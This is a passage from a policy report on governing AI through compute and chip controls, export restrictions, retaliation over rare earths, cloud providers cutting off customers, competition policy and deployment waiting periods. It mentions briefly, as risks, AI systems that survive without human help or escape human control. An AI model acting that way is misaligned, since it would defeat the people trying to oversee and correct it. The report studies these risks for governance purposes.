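Lowering the threshold also extends the rules to more and more people. Scher and Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a government would have to monitor a growing amount of compute or start with a very large amount. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a single H100 running for a year could do the work of today's 10^26-FLOP run after about eight years, or after about four if it improves tenfold a year. Progress may slow before then, but Barnett accepts that governing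 AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

To address training over the internet, Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters. When every participant holds a full copy of the model, each needs memory for the weights and the values that training tracks for them, usually about 16 bytes per weight. For Covenant-72B, that is 1.15 terabytes, which fits in the roughly 1.4 terabytes of eight B200s. A cap of half a terabyte would have ruled out this way of training the model, but it would also have applied to anyone with seven H100s, including many university laboratories.

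A memory limit works less well when participants hold only part of a model, as they did in Agora. So far Agora has done this only with a fairly small model and a considerable loss of efficiency. Barnett also mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, but expects competent operators could disguise them. Intelligence agencies might have more success, since a large secret project needs many people as well as many chips.

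### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | How governments could lose control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international inspection; states can't deter violations |
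| Difficult | Existing chips become untraceable; new chip production becomes untraceable; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or extra inference replace large training runs; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases an AI system that can survive without human help |

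The political losses are mostly easier to reverse than the technical ones. A state that refuses inspections can later accept them, and Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. No one can withdraw an efficient training method once it is public. Barnett rates distributed training as merely difficult to reverse, even though its methods are also published, possibly because it needs many chips, which a government could still find and collect.

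Some of these losses make others worse. A better algorithm is more useful to a secret developer if many untracked chips are already available to run it. Barnett therefore wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent from large data centres instead. This would leave fewer places to run better algorithms unobserved, though it would not slow algorithmic progress.

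Slowing algorithmic progress would require restrictions on research. Barnett thinks some restrictions would probably be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months, and suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. Tracking researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

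Barnett also argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That uncertainty is a reason to act soon, but it doesn't show how much a government should be willing to give up. The argument therefore supports measures that require little sacrifice, such as recording where new chips go, better than it supports restricting research.

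## Economic, diplomatic and political side effects

Some costs of upstream control are not specific to one input. For example, a US ban on chip exports can lead China to withhold metals, and a US rule on data centres can change how Malaysian banks lend.

### What suppliers lose

Nvidia's sales to customers in China and Hong Kong rose from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022, before the chip controls, to $17.1 billion three years later. Over the same period, these sales fell from 26% to 13% of Nvidia's revenue. Sales grew under the controls because Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market and demand for AI chips rose everywhere.

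If China had kept its 26% share of Nvidia's revenue and Nvidia's other sales had been the same, revenue from China would have been about $40 billion. That is $23 billion more than the actual figure, but the difference probably overstates the loss, because TSMC could not make enough chips for everyone and Nvidia sold to other customers much of what it could not sell to China.

The losses since April 2025 are easier to see. When the US government required a licence for the H20 chip, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders that it no longer expected to use. The later H200 licences have brought in very little revenue.

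Some toolmakers gained at first. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024, partly because Chinese factories feared they would soon be unable to buy the machines.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, examines American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. It compares each supplier's share price with what the rest of the market would predict. Over about 20 days around the announcement of the controls, the average supplier lost 2.5% of its market value, or $857 million, and the suppliers together lost $130 billion. Their profits and employment also fell afterwards, and they borrowed less from banks.

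The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not under controls, and the study found no sign that they replaced those customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

The $130 billion is investors' forecast of future losses, which could be wrong. The study also covers many technologies besides AI, and mostly the period before the AI boom. That boom has since made up for Nvidia's lost Chinese sales many times over, but companies that sold laboratory instruments or ordinary chips to China had no comparable gain.

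### Gallium, rare earths and purchasing bans

China has retaliated mainly by restricting exports of materials whose supply it dominates. It produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and about 60% of its germanium, used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. It began requiring export licences for both in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers.

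This did limited damage. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on the two metals would reduce American economic output by $3.4 billion, about 0.01 per cent. AI processors are made mostly of silicon, so the ban did not threaten them directly.

Rare earths gave China much more leverage, because carmakers and arms manufacturers need them for magnets. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week that May because it was short of magnets. In October 2025, China expanded the controls to cover some foreign products that contained tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, and gave special scrutiny to those meant for advanced chips. The United States similarly controls foreign chips made with American technology.

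Some of this pressure worked. In July 2025 American officials again allowed sales of chip-design software to China, as part of a deal that also covered rare earths. In November 2025 the United States began a one-year suspension of a new rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended its October controls.

These truces are short. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) adds that the two governments are still negotiating a broader trade deal. The suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium has a separate deadline, according to 王 (2026) in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*. Global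 Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that sales to the American military are still banned.

| Chinese measure | Announced | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling dual-use goods to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
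| Wider controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China has also restricted what its own companies buy. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market, according to the *Financial Times*. Reuters reported two months later that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Such bans reduce China's supply of American chips, as the US controls do, but they also guarantee that Huawei can sell every chip it can make.

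More retaliation may follow. The Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains in July 2026, when the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act moved closer to inclusion in the US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Five countries that now need licences

The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The first official reactions were mild. Singapore said it did not condone companies using the country to get around other countries' laws, and a Thai vice-minister said Thailand did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia was asking companies how the rule would affect investment. Josephine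 Teo, Singapore's minister for digital policy, was discussing the rule with American officials, according to *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026).

Malaysia has the most to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion), according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A property consultant in Johor, the main data-centre state, said investors had become choosier and projects dependent on Chinese customers might struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thought up to half of Southeast Asia's contracted future capacity might never be built.

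That last estimate comes from one anonymous person, and some of this capacity was probably speculative. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, roughly twice what all the world's AI chips drew at the end of 2025. Mustaffa's source said operators booked electricity far in advance to lock in the price, and reserved half of it for Chinese clients.

Three days before the bureau filed the November rule, bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had already stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Lenders knew about the Megaspeed investigations and expected tighter American controls.

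Malaysia has told its data centres to obey the American rule and to stop serving Megaspeed and six related companies that the United States has blacklisted. But its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants evidence before accusing anyone of illegal re-exports (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). Days earlier he had said that Malaysia might pass its own law to monitor data centres and their chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Such a law would be a useful side effect for the United States, because Malaysian officials can enter buildings that American inspectors need permission to visit.

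Brazil seems to have been less prepared. A day after the announcement, its government was still assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not explaining why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason may be a data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans to be the main customer. The licence requirement could also affect a supercomputer that the government wants to buy, according to Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (2026).

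Closer allies have objected to American controls too. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier, where chips were rationed, even though goods move freely within the EU's single market. The European Commission protested the same day. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration dropped the rule amid complaints from partners and allies.

### Other suppliers and the Dutch position

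The Bureau of Industry and Security says the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business. But having to wait for a licence gives buyers a reason to choose other suppliers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The Malaysian government distanced itself from the plan a day later, soon after the bureau warned that using Ascend chips anywhere might break US law.

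For now, few countries could switch from American chips to Huawei's, because Huawei cannot make enough even for China. But if Huawei can export in large quantities by 2030, say, the countries that have had the worst experience with American licences will be the easiest for it to win as customers, and the United States will have no say over the chips they buy.

The Netherlands has responded by taking back control of licensing for two older ASML machines. The United States restricted them in 2023 because they contained American parts. A year later the Dutch government extended its own licence requirement to both machines. This hardly changed the restriction, but it meant ASML could apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

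In 2025, a wider trade and technology dispute disrupted the supply of car chips that had nothing to do with AI. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes cheap chips for cars and packages about 70% of them in China. A new American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies threatened to cover it. That September, the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, citing fears that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production abroad. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and Honda had to cut car production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order taking control in November.

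### When a provider cuts off a customer

Governments that face no chip controls also worry about depending on American technology. In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, which leaves open what happened to Khan's own account. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

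In July 2025 Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. It did so because of EU sanctions, which weren't binding under Indian law. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service about a week after cutting it off.

Providers can also act without an order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft used the same power here as in Khan's case, though people who objected to his treatment might well approve of this decision.

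European governments have responded with money and new purchasing rules. In October 2025 the European Commission published a method for scoring how free a cloud service is from foreign control, and used it in a tender worth up to €180 million. The same year, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 official mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software. The EU's Data Act has made cloud services easier to leave since September 2025, and from 12 January 2027 it bans providers from charging customers to switch.

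American providers have tried to keep these customers. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight in court any order to suspend European services. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in January 2026, with its own local staff and management. Such arrangements reduce the risk that staff in the United States will shut off a service, but the parent company still has to obey American law. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities without French consent.

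A fully European cloud would still need chips that Nvidia designs and the US government can restrict. But its owner would be in a stronger position than a company that rents from an American provider, because the chips already installed would keep working for years if the US stopped granting new licences. That could change if future chips had a built-in off-switch.

### Competition policy and the value of few suppliers

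Sastry and colleagues see a concentrated supply chain as an advantage because a regulator has few companies to deal with, but the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman see it as a problem. Their paper *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* divides the industry into layers, from chips and cloud services through models to applications, and argues that a few companies dominate the lower layers. Those companies can charge too much, favour their own products and decide which start-ups survive. For instance, a cloud provider that also develops a model could give its own researchers new chips first and make a rival wait.

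Ordinary competition law mostly punishes such conduct afterwards, one case at a time. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in advance, like those that governments have long applied to railways and telephone networks. The main ones would affect upstream control in different ways. The effects in the last column are inferences from how the controls work, not claims that Narechania and Sitaraman make:

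| Rule | How it would work | Effect on upstream control |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | A cloud provider must serve all customers on the same terms | Small, if it may still refuse customers who fail identity checks |
| Separation | A cloud provider may not also develop models | Helpful, because it would no longer be reporting on itself or its rivals |
| Interoperability | Customers can move easily between providers | Harmful, because it is harder to add up one customer's compute |
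| Public cloud | The government offers its own computing service | Mixed, because officials see more but also gain power |
| Industrial policy | The government helps new manufacturers to enter | Harmful, because there are more factories to watch |

European regulators have concentrated on cloud services. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British market and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It calculated that prices 5% too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It also found that Microsoft's software licence terms put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage. It recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether the two companies' cloud businesses should face the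 EU's strictest rules for large digital platforms, and aimed to finish within a year.

Having more suppliers does conflict with safety, though the conflict is easy to exaggerate. Suppose each supplier has an independent 95% chance of carrying out its checks properly. The chance that all of them do so is 86% with three suppliers (0.95³) and 36% with twenty, and a developer who wants to avoid the checks needs to find only one careless supplier. This is a strong reason to value having few foundries and few suppliers of chipmaking machines, because a single unrecorded factory could supply a secret project.

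Ease of supervision is a weak reason to protect Amazon and Microsoft from competition, because a regulator could supervise thirty large cloud companies, as financial regulators supervise far more banks. However, easy switching between providers would help customers split a training run among them. To detect this, providers would need to share records about large customers, which would require an exception to competition law.

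Having few companies to regulate also creates problems for the regulator. Heim and colleagues warn that companies may try to capture the officials who oversee them. A government that runs its own services on Amazon's cloud can't easily threaten to shut it down. Controls also tend to increase concentration, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more sales than a start-up can.

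### Who could misuse these powers

Officials who can refuse a chip licence or order a cloud provider to drop a customer could use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. A government could delay a licence for a company that had criticised it, speed up one for a friendly company, or cut off a newspaper's servers. Heim and colleagues also mention corruption and the strengthening of authoritarian governments. More detailed monitoring would make such abuse easier, because officials would know who was using how much compute.

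There is already evidence that governments use these powers for purposes other than security. The US government takes a quarter of the proceeds from Nvidia's H200 sales to China. It collects this share as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government therefore earns money when its officials judge a sale safe and approve it. In 2025 the administration also reportedly tied chip licences for the United Arab Emirates to Emirati investment in the United States. Neither arrangement is necessarily corrupt, but both make it harder to believe that decisions about who gets chips are based on security alone.

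Heim and colleagues propose two kinds of safeguard. The first would limit officials' power by specifying in law which controls they may use, what information they may demand and which companies they may regulate, and by exempting small-scale computing. The second would make abuse easier to detect and correct through public comment on draft rules, appeals to the courts, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors, public reports and regular reviews of thresholds.

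American export controls lack some of the most important procedural safeguards. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual requirements for public comment and the usual route to judicial review, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. The Bureau of Industry and Security does invite comments, but its November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, 60 days before comments closed. The law also keeps licence applications confidential, which protects trade secrets but would make it hard for a company refused a licence for political reasons to show that officials had treated its rivals better.

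These exemptions exist because officials sometimes have to act before a buyer can stockpile. That justifies skipping public comment on an urgent ban, but hardly on a permanent system of licences. Congress could let urgent controls take effect at once and expire after, say, six months unless the bureau had held a proper consultation. It could also require the bureau to publish how many licences it granted and refused, by country and type of buyer, without naming companies.

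None of this would help a foreign country that the United States treated unfairly. According to Bernabei and colleagues, France's AI Commission said that President Biden's 2023 order on AI would reinforce American dominance by slowing development abroad. Poorer countries instead fear that they will have no compute at all. A UN advisory body has proposed "federated access", in which countries would pool computing resources.

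Several governments and companies have suggested an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would monitor chips and spread the benefits of AI. Poorer countries would have a vote in the agency, which they don't have in the US Commerce Department's decisions. But setting it up could take years. Bernabei and colleagues point out that the nuclear agency's statute came into force in 1957, eleven years after the first American plan for international control of nuclear material.

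## Which aims of AI governance need upstream control

The precondition claim has a strong form, in which every aim of AI governance needs some control of AI's inputs, and a weak form, in which only some aims do. Six common aims need very different amounts of such control:

| Aim | Can a downstream rule achieve it? | Upstream layer needed | Is that layer ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect consumers from a domestic product | Yes | None | Not applicable |
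| Make known developers assess and report risks | Yes | None, though cloud billing records would help auditors | The records exist, but regulators don't routinely use them |
| Stop a training run at a known domestic firm | Yes | None, though a cloud provider could enforce the order | Yes, for firms that rent their chips |
| Deny advanced AI to a hostile state | No, apart from making developers guard their weights | Chipmaking machines, chips, cloud services and weights | Partly |
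| Find a hidden developer | Only with luck | Factory counts, chip registries and cloud identity checks | Partly, and not for chips already sold |
| Verify an agreement between rival states | Not if it limits training | Monitoring of nearly all AI chips | Inspections are, but ways to find hidden chips are not |

### Products sold to the public

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in white ones. The commission also made the company delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The commission relied on a ban on unfair business practices that dates from 1938, and did not need to know which chips had run the system.

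Two months later a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

These cases refute the strong form of the claim. Both companies had an address, money and customers they wanted to keep, so a regulator or tribunal could make them obey. That would have been true even if they had used an open-weight model from China. Anthropic wants a federal law for frontier developers, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would still let states regulate child safety and consumer protection.

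Compensation works less well as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. This gap is a good argument for rules that apply before any harm occurs, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that regulation should add to liability rather than replace it. But such rules can apply to the developer and don't have to involve chips.

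### Reports from known developers

Three American states have passed laws of this kind. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, explain how they have assessed catastrophic risks before releasing a model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

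New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws use compute to help determine who has to comply, much as a company's turnover can determine whether it has to register for a tax. None of them restricts who may buy or rent a chip. The EU's AI Act uses its threshold of 10^25 operations in the same way. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of business users.

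Developers can work out the figure themselves. The Commission's guidelines let them start from the chips they used or from the size of the model:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens of training text}$$

Training a model with one trillion weights, all of them active, on 20 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the EU's and California's thresholds.

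A dishonest developer could report a lower number, though auditors, whistleblowers or a cloud provider's billing records might expose it. Weak penalties may be a bigger problem. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Legislators could fix that by raising the fine.

Barnett, who wants governments to be able to halt AI development, accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not be directly useful to a government that relies on liability or on reports from companies. But Barnett objects that such a government is settling for less certainty, and therefore less safety.

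### Thresholds based on compute or company size

Some critics think compute is a bad way to decide which developers to regulate. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. She pointed to a model with 8 billion weights that outperformed an older one with 176 billion. She recommended adjusting thresholds as new models are developed and combining them with other measures of risk.

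How much this matters depends on what the law does when a model crosses the threshold. If a harmless model exceeds California's threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork. If a dangerous model falls below it, the state may miss a report, but ordinary liability still applies. Hooker's argument is much more damaging to a law that bans training above a threshold and leaves everything below it alone, because such a law relies on the threshold to separate safe models from dangerous ones.

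In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI companies rather than individual models. The rules might apply, for example, to a developer that spent $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They wouldn't go out of date whenever someone found a cheaper way to train a model, and they could cover company-wide practices, such as how a developer protects its model weights and what it does with models it hasn't released.

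American lawmakers have partly adopted the idea. The state laws combine compute with revenue, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether the $500 million revenue limits free them from extra compliance work. One plausible reason is that large customers may demand the same documents from every supplier.

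A revenue test can also miss an important developer. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion, although it had no product to sell. A spending test would probably have covered it. Neither test would find a developer that kept its accounts secret, so regulation by company size works best where regulators already know the companies.

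### Stopping a training run at a known firm

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law that would go well beyond reporting. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and let the government control the pace of development more generally. According to the plan as quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the government could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.

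The government could do this without any control over chips. Anthropic's managers are identifiable people, and the company listed its shares in November 2026, so openly defying a court order would be ruinous. If it defied the order anyway, the government could order its cloud providers to stop serving it. A firm that owned its data centres would be harder to cut off, but officials would at least know where the data centres were.

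The most specific part of the plan is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a similar rule could work:

1. The developer saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint, during training. It calculates a hash of the weights and files it with an auditor.
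2. The waiting period starts. The developer may test the checkpoint for safety and go on training it, but may not use it for other work.
3. When the period ends, the developer may use that checkpoint internally.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

An auditor with access to the company's computers could calculate the hashes of the models in use and look for any that were missing from the records or still in their waiting period. This check would miss a model running on a cluster the auditor didn't know about. That is one reason to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could notice if a project or a group of colleagues disappeared from view.

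Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The waiting period might not slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because developers would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and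 a half to five months, and that the six-week training delay alone would delay it by two or three days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

If these estimates are right, the rule is too weak for its purpose, but it is still enforceable. A government could lengthen the wait or order a complete stop in the same way.

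A stricter order would make foreign competition a bigger problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that a domestic slowdown would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal.

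Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to keep export controls, and Mowshowitz reports that he also supports the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The government could order an American company to stop a training run without any of these measures, but they might let it keep the order in force for longer.

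### Denying advanced AI to a hostile state

A government can't fine a foreign army or send evaluators into its laboratories. At most, a domestic rule can make the country's own developers protect their weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to improve that protection and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

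All the other aims need upstream control, and some layers are much readier to provide it than others. The ban on selling extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China works now, but smugglers get around the chip licences, and the rule on renting chips to Chinese companies is too new to judge.

Even a complete set of controls would not deny a hostile state all advanced AI. North Korea could download Kimi K3 and run it on a single server with eight smuggled chips. Running thousands of copies for cyberattacks day and night would take thousands of such servers, and chip controls can make a real difference at that scale. For China, which trains its own strong models, the realistic aim is to limit how much it can train and run.

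### Finding a developer who stays hidden

California can't send a questionnaire to a developer it doesn't know about. It might learn about one from a disgruntled employee, a competitor or an electricity company, and a large project is easier for any of them to notice. A month-long run of 10^26 operations takes nearly 100,000 H100s, and few organisations could keep a site of that size secret.

A smaller project is much easier to hide. A developer needs about 80 H100s to perform 10^24 operations in a year. They fit in ten standard servers and draw about 100 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in an industrial building. So the need for upstream control depends on how much compute a dangerous model requires, and better algorithms keep reducing that amount.

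Al Ramiah and colleagues compare compute controls to income tax. Employers withhold the tax before they pay their workers, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. The comparison works particularly well for hidden developers, because chip sellers and cloud providers, like employers, have records of people who might not report themselves.

Governments could get factory counts and cloud records soon, so chips sold in earlier years are the main gap. Scher and colleagues don't expect these older chips to become unimportant as the supply of new ones grows, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the world's stock.

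### Verifying an agreement between rival states

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is meant to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in nearly every other country. It would limit the compute used to train any one model:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
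| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban would start at a hundredth of the compute at which California's duties begin. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would prohibit training another model like it, though people could keep using R1 and other existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so they chose a low limit.

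Neither country would trust the other's reports. Verification would therefore work roughly like this:

1. Governments look for existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
2. Owners move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
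3. Inspectors with continuing physical access check whether the chips there are running existing models or training new ones.
4. Officials follow new chips from the factory, so that none go to unmonitored sites.
5. Once engineers have developed tamper-resistant monitoring for chips, it replaces some of the inspections and permits a wider range of uses.

The cluster limit fits the ban on large training runs fairly well. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so a small laboratory could carry out a run that needed approval without seeking it.

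Small clusters could also train a model together over the internet, as was done for Covenant-72B. Each participant had at least eight B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so the limit would only just have applied to them. Fifty clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks if they lost no efficiency by being apart, though in practice it would take somewhat longer.

Better algorithms would weaken the limit further. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then to give the same protection the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines verification. They call such bans "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. Like Barnett, they would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers,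 and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, instead proposes an international agency that would receive reports of computation directly from the hardware. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved or raise it once developers could prove larger models were safe. Aguirre's design would need fewer inspectors but rely more on chip features that nobody has yet built securely.

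Inspectors could start work in declared data centres now. The main difficulty is undeclared ones, especially on military bases. Even an honest government would have trouble convincing its rival that it had hidden nothing. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. If rivals couldn't agree on a way to monitor their chips, they could switch them off and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing for declared chips, but it would also end their useful work.

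Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. Less ambitious agreements need far less verification. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments can run one without counting chips.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether governments should try to restrict AI's spread at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defence in email filters and other systems attackers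 must get past.

They also warn that restriction can make a society more fragile. If only a few organisations have powerful models, defenders get less practice, and one leak can give attackers an ability that nobody has prepared for. Enforcing the restrictions would also require surveillance and concentrate power.

This argument is strong for fraud and for much of cybersecurity, where people can repair a flaw once they know about it. It is weaker where one successful attack could kill millions. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example of a technology where attacks are cheap and defence is very hard. They add that attackers may have better tools for a while even if defenders eventually win. Resilience measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would still help but might not be enough.

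The deeper disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have time to adapt, and they doubt that AI will escape human control in the way Scher and colleagues fear. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That counts against slow progress inside the laboratories, but Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly writing about how slowly the rest of society adopts their inventions.

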